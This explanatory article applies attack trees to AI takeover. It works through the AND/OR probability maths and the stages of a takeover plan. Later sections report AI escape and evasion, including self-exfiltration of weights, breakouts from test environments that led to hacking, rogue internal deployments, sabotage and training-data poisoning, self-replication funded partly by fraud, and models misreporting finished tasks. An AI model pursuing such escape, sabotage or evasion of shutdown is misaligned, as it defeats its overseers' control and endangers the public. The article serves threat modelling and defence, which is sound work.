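# AND/OR attack trees of AI takeover plans

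## Attack trees and the question of AI takeover

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. The goal is at the top, subgoals branch out below it, and the analyst divides each subgoal further until only single actions remain. Security engineers have drawn attack trees since the 1990s for targets such as computer networks, voting systems and buildings. Attack trees can also lay out the plans an artificial intelligence (AI) might use to take power from humanity. They are useful here because people who disagree about the danger often disagree, without noticing, about how many separate things the AI would have to get right.

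An AI takeover happens when an AI system, or several together, gains lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Writers on the subject usually mean a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A system that blacks out a region for a week does great harm, but this is not a takeover because its control does not last. Nor is it a takeover when a government willingly hands a task to an AI and can take it back.

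Policy writers more often use the term "loss of control", which in ordinary use also covers cases where people can no longer control an AI system but it does not take over. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) treats loss of control as a problem of indications and warning. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) focuses on defence and intelligence agencies, and lists structured threat modelling as one way to decide which of an AI system's permissions deserve attention first. Attack trees are one threat modelling technique. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* covers a different danger, in which a small group of people uses AI to seize power. This falls outside the definition of AI takeover because humans end up in charge.

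In most takeover plans, the AI at some point gains enough advantage over everyone else to secure control of the world. This is called a "decisive strategic advantage" in the literature. An AI could have this advantage and still fail to take over, for example if the machines it runs on broke down and nobody repaired them.

An attack tree can help to test the weakest-link argument about superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". According to this argument, a superintelligence needs only one undefended route to power, and it would find that route because it is better at searching than the defenders are. Defending the other routes would therefore achieve little.

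The online essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* comes close to this. It asks whether defensive AI that follows its operators' intentions could hold off an AI capable of takeover, and finds a fundamental asymmetry because the defensive AI has to operate within legal constraints. That asymmetry concerns the means each side may use, whereas the weakest-link argument depends on how many things each side must do, which an attack tree records.

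### Schneier's safe

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier brought the method to a wide audience with a magazine article, *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), which begins with the example of a safe. The attacker's goal is to open the safe, and there are four ways to do so: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so the diagram joins them with an OR gate.

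Learning the combination has subgoals of its own. The attacker can find it written down somewhere or get it from the owner, for example by eavesdropping. Eavesdropping works only if the attacker is listening to a conversation and the owner says the combination during it. An AND gate joins these two subgoals, and it succeeds only when everything below it has succeeded.

A step, or leaf, is an action that the analyst does not divide any further. A route is a subgoal under an OR gate, one of several ways to reach the same goal. A stage is a subgoal under an AND gate, and the plan fails without it. For example, cutting the safe open is a route to the goal, while getting the owner to say the combination is a stage of the eavesdropping plan. Either can also be a step if the analyst does not divide it further.

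Once the tree is complete, the analyst gives each step a value and works upward. Schneier first marks every step as possible or impossible. In his made-up example, only two attacks are possible, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. He then replaces the marks with prices. An OR gate takes the price of its cheapest branch, since the attacker will not pay more than necessary. An AND gate takes the sum of its branches, since the attacker must pay for all of them.

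Once each attack has a price, the tree can show how much protection a countermeasure adds. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. Suppose the safe's owner pays that person more, so that a successful bribe costs $80,000. The cheapest such attack is then to hire thugs and threaten someone, which costs $60,000. Raising the cost of a bribe by $60,000 therefore raises the cost of opening the safe by only $40,000.

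Schneier makes the same point about PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. Its users worried about whether to choose a 1,024-bit or a 2,048-bit key. His tree shows many ways to read encrypted mail without attacking the encryption, most of them far easier, so the longer key hardly matters. He compares relying on a longer key to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence all the way round would work better. This weakest-link reasoning is sound here because the attacker has a single goal and any one of the methods achieves it.

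### From missile accidents to attackers

Attack trees descend from fault trees, which engineers use to study accidents. According to Ericson's (1999) history of the technique, H. Watson of Bell Labs developed it with A. Mearns around 1961 for the US Air Force, to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing's manual *Fault Tree for Safety* dates the work at Bell Labs to 1962. Boeing later applied the method to the whole Minuteman system and then to aircraft.

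The manual's rule for choosing between the two gates also applies to attack trees. If an event would by itself bring about the event above it, the analyst uses an OR gate. Otherwise, the analyst works out what is necessary and sufficient for the higher event and joins those things with an AND gate. In one of the manual's examples, a landing aircraft leaves the runway because of a failed anti-skid unit, a slippery runway and a severe crosswind, none of which would have been enough alone.

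In 1991, Jonathan Weiss's "threat logic trees" extended the method from accidents to attacks. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), a survey of the field, identifies them as the first graphical technique for modelling attacks. Weiss presented the paper at a conference held in Washington on 1–4 October 1991, according to NIST's *Proceedings of the 14th National Computer Security Conference* (1991), although some accounts date it to 1982. The goal in Weiss's tree was to gain administrator privileges on a Unix computer. He also supplied the procedure that Schneier later used, in which the analyst assigns values to the leaves and combines them gate by gate up to the root.

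The term "attack trees" came later. According to Kordy and colleagues, it first appeared in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (1998), by Salter, Saydjari, Schneier and a fourth author. Some of the earlier work seems to have been secret. Amenaza Technologies, which sells attack-tree software, notes in its short history *Attack Tree Origins* that the 1998 paper grew out of a working group sponsored by the US National Security Agency, and guesses that the idea arose in the late 1980s or early 1990s. By 2013, Kordy and colleagues had counted more than 30 related methods.

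### What an adversary changes

Fault trees and attack trees use the same gates, but a component that wears out behaves differently from an attacker who plans. Boeing's manual describes a system with a safety monitor that detects when component A fails and prevents disaster. Disaster therefore requires A to fail while the monitor is out of order, which is rare if the two break down for unrelated reasons. An attacker who understands the system would disable the monitor first rather than wait for both to fail by chance.

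The best-known image of this difference comes from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer*. Ordinary engineering deals with Murphy's computer, on which whatever can go wrong eventually does, while security engineering deals with Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In his foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier adds that such an adversary tries again and again.

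Anderson and Needham also found that designers often protect the wrong thing. One maker of prepaid electricity meters protected the amount of credit on its tokens but not the price per unit, so a meter could run almost forever on one token. That combination might have taken decades to occur by chance, but someone looking for it only had to notice that the price was unprotected.

An OR gate means something different when there is an adversary. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compares how fault trees and attack trees define the gate's value. In a fault tree, it is the probability that at least one of the faults below the gate occurs, because any of them might. In an attack tree, it is the value of the most promising branch, because the attacker will take that one. Which definition suits an AI takeover depends on whether the AI would get to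 try more than one route.

Salter and colleagues describe adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance of risk, and argue that a defender need only consider countermeasures against attacks that fit the adversary. Schneier's examples are organised criminals, who will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison; terrorists, who will die for their goal; and bored graduate students, who will usually do nothing illegal. With each profile, the defender can rule out part of the tree. One can read the weakest-link argument as the claim that a defender facing a superintelligence can rule out nothing, since the superintelligence would have the skill for every branch and nothing to deter it from any of them. This claim about the attacker doesn't settle whether the branches are joined by AND or OR.

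### An example tree

Published accounts of takeover tend to contain both AND and OR gates, though few show them in a diagram. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, a page from a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, presents its story as one of many ways a takeover could happen, which is an OR. It also lists several capabilities that the AI would require, which is an AND. The essay on offence and defence likewise describes one type of takeover as a sequence in which the AI first embeds itself in the economy and perhaps in government, then gathers physical resources, and finally strikes.

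The tree below is a simplified plan of this sort. It labels every gate, a precaution that Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, shows to be worthwhile. He writes out a small tree for an attack on voting equipment as an indented list, with "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access" one under the other, and the reader cannot tell whether the attacker needs both or either. (The attacker needs both.)

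- AI takeover (AND: all five stages)
  - Escape: 0.5
  - Compute: 0.6
  - Evading shutdown: 0.4
  - Decisive power (OR: any one of three routes)
    - Route A: 0.3
    - Route B: 0.3
    - Route C: 0.3
  - Upkeep of infrastructure: 0.5

Escape means the AI starts running outside the control of the people responsible for it. Compute means it obtains enough hardware to keep running and carry out the rest of the plan. Evading shutdown means it keeps running while people try to find it and switch it off. Decisive power has the meaning given above, and the three letters stand for whatever routes to it the reader finds most plausible. Upkeep of infrastructure means the power stations, factories and data centres the AI depends on keep working when humans no longer maintain them willingly.

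Four of the five stages are not divided further, so each is also a step and has its own value. The value for the fifth stage, decisive power, is calculated by combining its three routes. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow, so 0.4 is not an estimate of how likely an AI is to evade shutdown. Using five stages is also a simplification, and a real analyst would break each one down much further.

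Shostack says that most attack trees are OR trees, and he advises beginners to draw them that way. In his own example, an attacker can get into a building through a door, a window, a wall or the roof, and any one of these is enough. The example takeover tree has an AND at the top because a takeover requires more than getting in. A large part of the dispute over the weakest-link argument is about whether the AND belongs there.

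### Probability and independence

The values in the example tree are probabilities from 0 (it will not happen) to 1 (it certainly will). Analysts can estimate the probability that a switch or valve will fail by counting past failures, and Boeing's manual recommends using the operating histories of similar systems with similar parts. There is no record of past AI takeovers, so a probability in a takeover tree expresses somebody's confidence, and two well-informed people may give very different figures.

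A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Boeing's analysts use a special gate for it. For example, a fault in an aircraft's directional controls may swing the nose to one side during take-off, but the aircraft will not always leave the runway. To calculate the probability of the accident, the analyst also needs the probability that the pilot cannot correct the swing once it has started. Similarly, an analyst of a takeover plan needs the probability that the AI obtains compute given that it has escaped.

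Two events are independent, as two coin tosses are, when learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The manual returns to its slippery runway example to show that faults in a landing aircraft are often not independent. If an engine fails at the critical moment, the pilot cannot correct the slide. If it fails well before touchdown, the pilot can plan the approach around the loss and treat the runway with more caution, so an accident is less likely than one would expect from adding up the faults.

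Success at one stage of a takeover could raise or lower the chance of success at another. An AI skilled enough to escape is probably skilled enough to obtain compute, so success at the first makes success at the second more likely. But if people notice the escape, they will start searching for the AI, which lowers its chance of evading shutdown. Kordy and colleagues warn that calculating probabilities from the leaves upward requires extra assumptions, such as the mutual independence of all the leaves, and that without them a different method is needed. The example tree starts from independence because it is the simplest case and because the effect of dependence can only be seen by comparison with it.

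### Which side each gate favours

An OR gate favours the attacker because any one of the routes below it is enough. The defender has to block all of them, so work on a well-guarded route is wasted if the attacker takes another. Adding a route can raise the attacker's chances but not lower them. The attacker can also choose a route after seeing where the defences are.

Under an AND gate, by contrast, the attacker must succeed at every stage, so the defender has to stop only one. Adding another necessary stage can only lower the attacker's chance of success. The defender can focus on the stage that is easiest to stop and need not be good at stopping the others.

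In the example tree, an OR gate joins Routes A, B and C, so a defender who closes Route A completely still leaves the other two open. An AI that finds one of them undefended is sure to gain decisive power if it gets that far. But an AND gate joins this step to the others, so the AI must also escape, find compute, evade shutdown and keep the infrastructure running. A defender who could guarantee that shutdown works would stop the plan whichever route the AI planned to use, even without knowing that Route C existed.

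## How success probabilities combine at AND and OR gates

An AND gate favours the defender and an OR gate favours the attacker. The size of the advantage depends on the probabilities below the gate. When the steps are independent, two formulas give the probability of success at each gate, and they are enough to work out the whole example tree by hand.

### The two formulas

The attacker's chance of success at an AND gate is the product of the chances of the steps below the gate. In the example tree, the AI escapes with probability 0.5 and obtains compute with probability 0.6. In 100 imagined attempts, it escapes 50 times and also obtains compute in 30 of those 50, so its chance of doing both is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

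Independence is what allows the analyst to use the same 0.6 whether or not the AI has escaped. Without independence the analyst can still multiply, but must use the chain rule. For three events A, B and C, the probability that all of them happen is

P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B)

where P(B|A) is the conditional probability of B given A, and P(C|A,B) that of C given both A and B. The chain rule holds for any events, dependent or not. An analyst who estimates each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded can therefore multiply the results safely. The mistake is to multiply figures that somebody estimated for each stage in isolation. If an AI that has already escaped has a 0.9 chance of obtaining compute, rather than 0.6, its chance of doing both is 0.45, and the probability of the whole plan rises by half.

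The attacker fails at an OR gate only if every route fails, so the probability of success is 1 minus the product of the (1 − p)'s. Each of the three routes to decisive power has a 0.3 chance of working and so a 0.7 chance of failing. All three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the chance that at least one works is 0.657. Adding the three 0.3s would give 0.9, which is too high because it counts a case once for each route that would work.

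### One try or all of them

The OR formula assumes that the attacker can try every route. If the attacker gets only one try, the gate's value is the largest p below it. The survey by Kordy and colleagues traces this pair of rules to work by Yager in 2005. Yager thought that in most situations an attacker could not realistically keep trying actions until one succeeded, and proposed the largest-p rule as the alternative.

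For a takeover, the choice between the rules depends on what happens after a failed bid for decisive power. If people respond by finding the AI and shutting it down, it gets only one try, and the gate's probability of success is 0.3. If the AI can survive one failure but not two, the probability is 0.51. If it can survive two failures, the probability is 0.657.

An attacker can also try several routes at the same time. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) uses a model in which the attacker attempts all the chosen steps at once and incurs the cost of each, whether or not it succeeds. If the routes are independent, the chance of success is the same as when the attacker tries them in turn and stops at the first success, but the expected cost is higher. If each of the three routes cost one unit, attempting all three at once would cost three units, while trying them in turn would cost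 2.19 on average.

The largest-p rule also assumes that the attacker cannot tell in advance which route will work. Suppose that each 0.3 expresses the defenders' uncertainty about whether a route is open, and that the AI can find out by studying the routes without anyone noticing. It then needs only one try, and its chance is back at 0.657, since it fails only if all three routes are closed. Being good at searching can therefore raise the attacker's chance as much as extra tries would. The weakest-link argument is right about this, but only for the OR gate.

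### Ten routes and five stages

AND and OR gates differ most in trees that contain only one kind of gate. Suppose a plan needs only one of ten routes to work, and each has a 10% chance. An attacker who can try them all succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, while an attacker who can try only one succeeds with probability 10%. If a defender closed nine of the routes completely, the attacker would still have a 10% chance. To bring the 65% down to 3% by reducing all ten equally, the defender would have to cut each route's chance from 10% to about 0.3%.

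If a plan has five stages, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the attacker gets through all five with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. To have an even chance overall, the attacker would need a chance of about 0.87 at every stage. Each stage is five times as likely to succeed as each route in the other plan, but the plan as a whole is about one-twentieth as likely to work.

### The example tree worked through

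The example tree mixes the two shapes, with a small OR below a large AND. The three routes combine to give 0.657 for decisive power, and the five stages then multiply:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.657 × 0.5 = 0.039

The AI takes over with probability 3.9%. If it can try only one route, 0.3 replaces 0.657 and the result is 1.8%.

Decisive power is the most likely of the five stages to succeed because there are three routes to it, although each route is less likely to succeed than any other step in the tree. More routes would make the stage even more likely to succeed, but they could not raise the plan's overall chance of success above 6%, which is the chance that the other four stages all succeed. If an AI were certain to find an undefended route to decisive power, its overall chance of success would rise by about two percentage points.

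That ceiling comes from invented numbers, and it would be much higher if the other four stages were easy. If each had a 0.9 chance of success, all four would succeed 66% of the time, and the AI's skill at finding routes would matter a great deal.

### How much each step matters

If the defender closes Route A completely, the AI's chance of gaining decisive power falls from 0.657 to 0.51, and the plan's total chance of success falls from 3.9% to 3.1%. Halving the AI's chance of evading shutdown instead, from 0.4 to 0.2, lowers the total further, to 2.0%. If the AI has only one try, closing Route A leaves the total at 1.8%, because Routes B and C are just as likely to succeed.

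Reliability engineers have a standard measure for such comparisons, the Birnbaum importance of a step. It is the derivative, or rate of change, of the total probability with respect to the probability of that step. When the steps are independent, it equals the total probability if the step is certain to succeed minus the total probability if the step is certain to fail. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) also describes it as the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the outcome depends on it.

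Evading shutdown is critical when the other four stages all succeed, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.657 × 0.5 = 0.099. Route A is critical only when the other four stages succeed and Routes B and C both fail, which happens with probability 0.06 × 0.49 = 0.029.

| Step | Probability | Birnbaum importance |
|---|---|---|
| Evading shutdown | 0.4 | 0.099 |
| Escape | 0.5 | 0.079 |
| Upkeep of infrastructure | 0.5 | 0.079 |
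| Compute | 0.6 | 0.066 |
| Route A, B or C (each) | 0.3 | 0.029 |

Among the steps directly under the AND gate, the least likely has the highest importance. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) similarly finds that in machines that need all their parts, the least reliable part is the most important. The routes don't follow this pattern because each has two substitutes.

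If the steps are independent, the total probability is linear in each step's probability, so Birnbaum importance gives the effect of a large change as accurately as that of a small one. For example, lowering the chance of evading shutdown by 0.2 lowers the total by 0.2 × 0.099, or about two percentage points. The effects of several changes do not simply add up, however. Closing the first route takes 0.9 percentage points off the total, closing the second takes off another 1.3, and closing the third takes off the remaining 1.8. Because the last closure gives the largest reduction, a defender who has to stop halfway gains fairly little. Birnbaum importance also leaves out the cost of each change, which a defender with a limited budget has to consider.

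### From the leaves to the root

The calculation above worked from the leaves to the root, a procedure that Weiss introduced and Schneier took up. This bottom-up algorithm visits every node once, so a tree with twice as many nodes takes about twice as long. It also works for other quantities, each with its own rule for AND gates and its own rule for OR gates.

| Quantity | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
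| Chance of success, all routes tried | 1 minus the product of the (1 − p)'s | product |
| Chance of success, one route tried | largest | product |
| Lowest cost | smallest | sum |
| Shortest time, steps one after another | smallest | sum |
| Shortest time, steps side by side | smallest | largest |
| Least skill required | smallest | largest |

Under the skill rule, an attacker who needs several steps only has to be good enough for the hardest one. A long chain is then no harder than its hardest stage, so someone who thinks of a superintelligence purely in terms of skill will see little protection in an AND gate. But each uncertain stage lowers the probability that the whole chain succeeds.

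The choice of rules depends on what the analyst wants to know. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) points out that "What are the costs of the considered scenario?" has no definite answer, because it doesn't specify whose costs these are, whether they are the lowest or the average, or whether the attacker can use a tool twice. In the paper's example, an attacker can get at a server through an insider attack, which needs an internal connection for €100 and a colleague's login details for €200, or can steal the machine for €400. The lowest cost to the attacker, without reuse of tools, is €300. "How likely is an AI takeover?" is just as incomplete until the analyst specifies how many tries the AI gets.

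In *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), Mauw and Oostdijk worked out when the bottom-up algorithm gives a consistent answer. They first had to define what an attack tree means, which Schneier had left informal. On their definition, a tree stands for a set of attacks, and each attack is a collection of lowest-level steps. Their example, a tree of ways to get a free lunch, contains six attacks, one of which is to order a meal and leave through the bathroom window. Two trees are equivalent if they contain the same attacks, even if the steps are grouped into different subgoals.

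A calculation should give equivalent trees the same value, and Mauw and Oostdijk proved that it does if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. Lowest cost meets this condition, because the cost of escape plus the cheaper of two routes equals the cost of the cheaper of two complete plans that each include escape.

The cost of defence fails the test because working up the tree can give a different answer from listing the complete plans. Suppose there are three plans, each needing escape and a different route. Preventing escape costs 5 and closing each route costs 4. Working up the tree, the defender compares 5 for preventing escape with 12 for closing all three routes, and chooses 5. An analyst who instead finds the cheapest way to stop each plan separately would close each route, for a total of 12. The correct answer is 5, because preventing escape stops all three plans at once.

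Most later research on attack-tree calculations has followed Mauw and Oostdijk's approach, according to *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025). In *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*, Mantel and Probst object that their definition leaves out what counts as reaching the goal at the root, because a set of steps does not settle this. One choice they identify is whether the goal must hold only at some moment or must continue to hold. A thief who has had the money for a minute may count as successful, but an AI takeover by definition has to last, so the example tree includes upkeep of infrastructure.

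The algorithm cannot improve the probabilities at the leaves, which are hard to obtain even for ordinary cyberattacks. In *How hard can it be?*, Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024) take theirs from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques used in known campaigns, by counting how often attackers used each technique for a given purpose. The catalogue has no success rates, so these figures measure how popular a technique is rather than how well it works. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool that generates attack trees automatically. The tool starts with a rough probability for each step, based on features such as the step's category and depth in the tree, then adjusts it and combines the results through the gates.

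### Steps that must come in order

An ordinary AND gate requires all its steps but does not fix their order. Many plans have steps that must happen in order, and analysts model these with a sequential AND gate, also called an ordered or priority AND. Mantel and Probst give the example of a thief who wants money from a cash machine. To copy a bank card, the thief has to install a card reader before reading the data. A thief who takes the card and the PIN from a customer can get them in either order.

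Analysts used ordered gates informally for years before *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) defined them mathematically without changing the meaning of ordinary attack trees. If the steps are independent, their order doesn't affect the probability that all of them succeed, which is the product of their individual probabilities. But it does affect how long the plan takes. Two three-month steps take three months in parallel and six in sequence, which gives defenders twice as long to notice.

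In the example tree, the AI has to escape before it can evade a search, and it has to arrange upkeep of the infrastructure only once humans stop maintaining it willingly. This order makes the chain rule easy to apply, because the analyst can estimate each stage given the ones before it. Evading shutdown doesn't fit neatly into the order, since the AI has to keep doing it during the other stages. Its probability of 0.4 therefore has to cover the whole period, and should be lower for a slower plan.

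### One step in two branches

The bottom-up algorithm can give the wrong result when the same step appears in more than one place. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of an intruder who must get past a turnstile and then through a secured door to enter an office. The intruder can pass the turnstile by distracting the guard, for $30, or by using a forged badge, for $100. The same badge opens the door, or the intruder can follow an employee in, for $80.

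The algorithm takes the cheaper option at each obstacle, $30 and $80, for a total of $110. But an intruder who forges one badge and uses it at both obstacles pays only $100. The algorithm misses this plan because it rejects the badge as too expensive at the turnstile, without taking into account that the same badge also opens the door. If the two obstacles needed different badges, $110 would be correct.

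The same problem affects probabilities. Suppose that each of the three steps works with probability 0.5, and that a badge good enough for the turnstile is also good enough for the door. The algorithm calculates the probability of getting past each obstacle as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, then multiplies the two probabilities to get 0.5625. This is wrong because it treats the badge working at the turnstile and the badge working at the door as independent events, although the badge either works at both or fails at both.

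The remedy is to consider each outcome of the shared step separately. If the badge works, the intruder gets in. If it fails, the intruder has to both distract the guard and follow an employee, which succeeds with probability 0.25. The true probability of success is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625.

A binary decision diagram does this systematically. It is a flow chart that asks about one step at a time, always in the same order, with one arrow for "succeeds" and another for "fails", and every path through it ends in success or failure of the whole attack. For the office, the first question is about the badge. If the badge works, the path ends in success. If not, the next questions are about the guard and the employee. Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022), in *BDDs Strike Back*, calculate the probability at each question as

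p × (value if the step succeeds) + (1 − p) × (value if it fails)

and work back from the ends of the chart to the first question. No path asks about the same step twice, so nothing gets counted twice. The difference between the two values at the first question is also the Birnbaum importance of that step, which for the badge is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) extends the method to costs and other quantities. For costs, the method compares, at each question, the cost of continuing without the step to the cost of paying for the step and continuing. In the office example, it compares $110 without the badge to $100 with it, so it finds the right answer.

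The drawback of a decision diagram is that it can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the order of the questions affects how large it gets. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga proved that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every such tree. In practice the diagrams are often manageable. Basgöze and colleagues tested their software on 215 fault trees, the largest of which had 1,567 basic events. For some quantities, such as the least skill required, the bottom-up algorithm gives the right answer even when branches share steps, because needing the same skill twice is no harder than needing it once.

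No step in the example tree appears twice, so 3.9% is exact if the steps are independent. But an analyst can easily introduce the error by redrawing the tree. Suppose the analyst lists three complete takeover plans, one for each route, and joins them with an OR gate. This tree is equivalent to the original by Mauw and Oostdijk's definition. Each plan has a probability of 1.8%, and the OR formula combines the three to give 5.3%. This is too high because all three plans begin with the same escape and rely on the same compute, so a failure at either stage stops them all. Anyone who combines the probabilities of separate takeover stories as if the stories were independent will overstate the total in the same way.

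## The stages every takeover plan is said to need

The figure of 3.9% for the example tree holds only if the plan needs all five stages. If the plan can succeed without one, that stage's probability drops out of the product and the total rises. Without compute, the total is 6.6%. Anyone who puts an AND at the top of a takeover tree therefore has to show that every stage is necessary, and a critic can challenge a stage with just one plausible plan that succeeds without it. Escape, compute, evading shutdown and upkeep of infrastructure can all be challenged this way, but the dispute over decisive power is mostly about how many routes lead to it.

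Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build an AND into their risk measure in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They score AI models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiply the three scores because, they argue, the risk is high only when all three coincide. They ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases, and the combined score correlated at 0.84 with the models' failure rates (1 would be a perfect match). This is weaker evidence for the AND than it seems, because a case counted as a failure only if the model both completed the harmful objective and got past the monitor, so the definition of failure already contained two of the three requirements.

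METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses a similar trio of means, motive and opportunity. The example tree leaves out motive because it starts with an AI that is already trying to take over. Anyone who doubts that such an AI will exist can multiply the 3.9% by the probability that it will.

A stage of a takeover plan can mean an outcome or a task. "The AI is still running at the end" is an outcome, and a takeover without it is hard to imagine. "The AI defeats people's efforts to switch it off" is a task, which the AI can skip if nobody tries. The same stage may therefore be necessary as an outcome but optional as a task, and much of the disagreement about takeover plans comes from confusing the two.

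### Escaping the operator's control

The familiar form of escape is self-exfiltration, in which an AI copies its own weights to machines elsewhere. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, which a cybersecurity practitioner published online in 2026, calls self-exfiltration a prerequisite for autonomous replication if the developer keeps the weights private. The matrix sorts a rogue agent's possible actions under six tactics, from discovering its surroundings to surviving attempts to remove it. Each action gets one of four ratings. "Full" means that agents have done all of it, "partial" that they have done some of it, "theoretical" that it has been proposed in the literature, and "proposed" that the idea originates in the matrix.

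Copying weights out is rated "partial" because agents have done it under simple security but struggle against layered defences. Breaking out of a container, the walled-off software environment in which an agent usually runs, is also rated "partial". Most of the "full" ratings are for finding or copying information. All the ratings are based on published tests. Many of these tests are a year or more old, and often the testers had told the agent to do what they were measuring.

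Some newer cases happened by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic said that its models had broken out of isolated test environments, reached the open internet and hacked three organisations, none of which noticed, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026). The company had eased its usual safeguards for the tests. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got out of its test environment and hacked a startup the same month. Reaching the internet falls short of escape as the example tree uses the term, because the company can still switch off the machines running the model. But it shows that isolation can fail even when nobody intends to test it.

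An AI can escape its developer's control without leaving the developer's computers. It can do this through a rogue deployment, which is a set of AI agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 reproduces the company's list of eight pathways to harm, which has separate entries for self-exfiltration and for a persistent rogue deployment inside the company. In an attack tree, these are two branches under an OR gate for escape.

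The best evidence on the internal route comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and published evidence to assess whether the agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

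METR acknowledges the limits of this pilot. Any company could have quietly withdrawn before approving the release of its information, and companies could redact or anonymise what concerned them. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. Still, no earlier outside assessment had covered several companies with this much access.

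Other entries on Anthropic's list don't require the model to escape in either way. A model could sabotage safety research, plant backdoors in code to help later misaligned models, poison the training data of its successors, or distort decisions inside a major government. In each case the model stays where it was deployed and deliberately does part of its assigned work badly. Its operators can still switch it off at any time, but they don't know that they should.

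By definition, every takeover requires that people lose the ability to correct the AI at some point. In the sabotage plans this may come last, so a plan does not have to begin with an AI escaping from a laboratory. A model with public weights is a mixed case. Nobody has to steal the weights, but the person who downloaded them remains the model's operator until it gets beyond that person's control.

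### Compute and money

An AI running outside its developer's data centre needs hardware. The largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, and only data centres can run models that large (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The AI could rent the machines, which takes money and usually an identity, or hijack them.

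METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) describes how AI agents outside human control might make money, partly through fraud, spend it on compute, and multiply while hiding from the authorities. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale if the agents were capable enough. Tests would be needed to determine whether they were.

The first large set of tests was RepliBench (2025), which Black and colleagues built at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. They divided replication into four domains: obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when given the hardest versions. They concluded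 that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time but were improving fast.

Ten tries is generous. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds on average once in 15 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. RepliBench also measured the parts of a plan rather than the whole. If the plan needs every part, one that always fails is enough to stop it, so a model that passes 15 of the 20 task families is not necessarily three-quarters of the way to carrying out the plan.

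The models could rent suitable cloud computers and handle cryptocurrency, and had some success in persuading simulated people to pay them. But they failed completely at a test based on the "know your customer" identity checks that banks use, so AISI expected them to face serious barriers in the ordinary financial system without human helpers. Some of the failures may have understated what the models could do, because models occasionally reported finishing a task they had not started, or identified the task as a simulation and refused to continue.

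An identity check blocks a plan only if the AI has to pass it in person. If the AI can recruit "human helpers" to pass it, or steal compute instead of buying it, the check is an obstacle on only one route through the tree. In the threat matrix, acquiring funds, recruiting humans and hijacking compute are each rated "partial".

AI agents have become much better at replicating since RepliBench. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether agents could break into a computer and leave a working copy of a model there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% in a year. The agents had no advance information about the target machines' weaknesses. In one run, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters started in the United States and made working copies of itself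 in Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes per hop.

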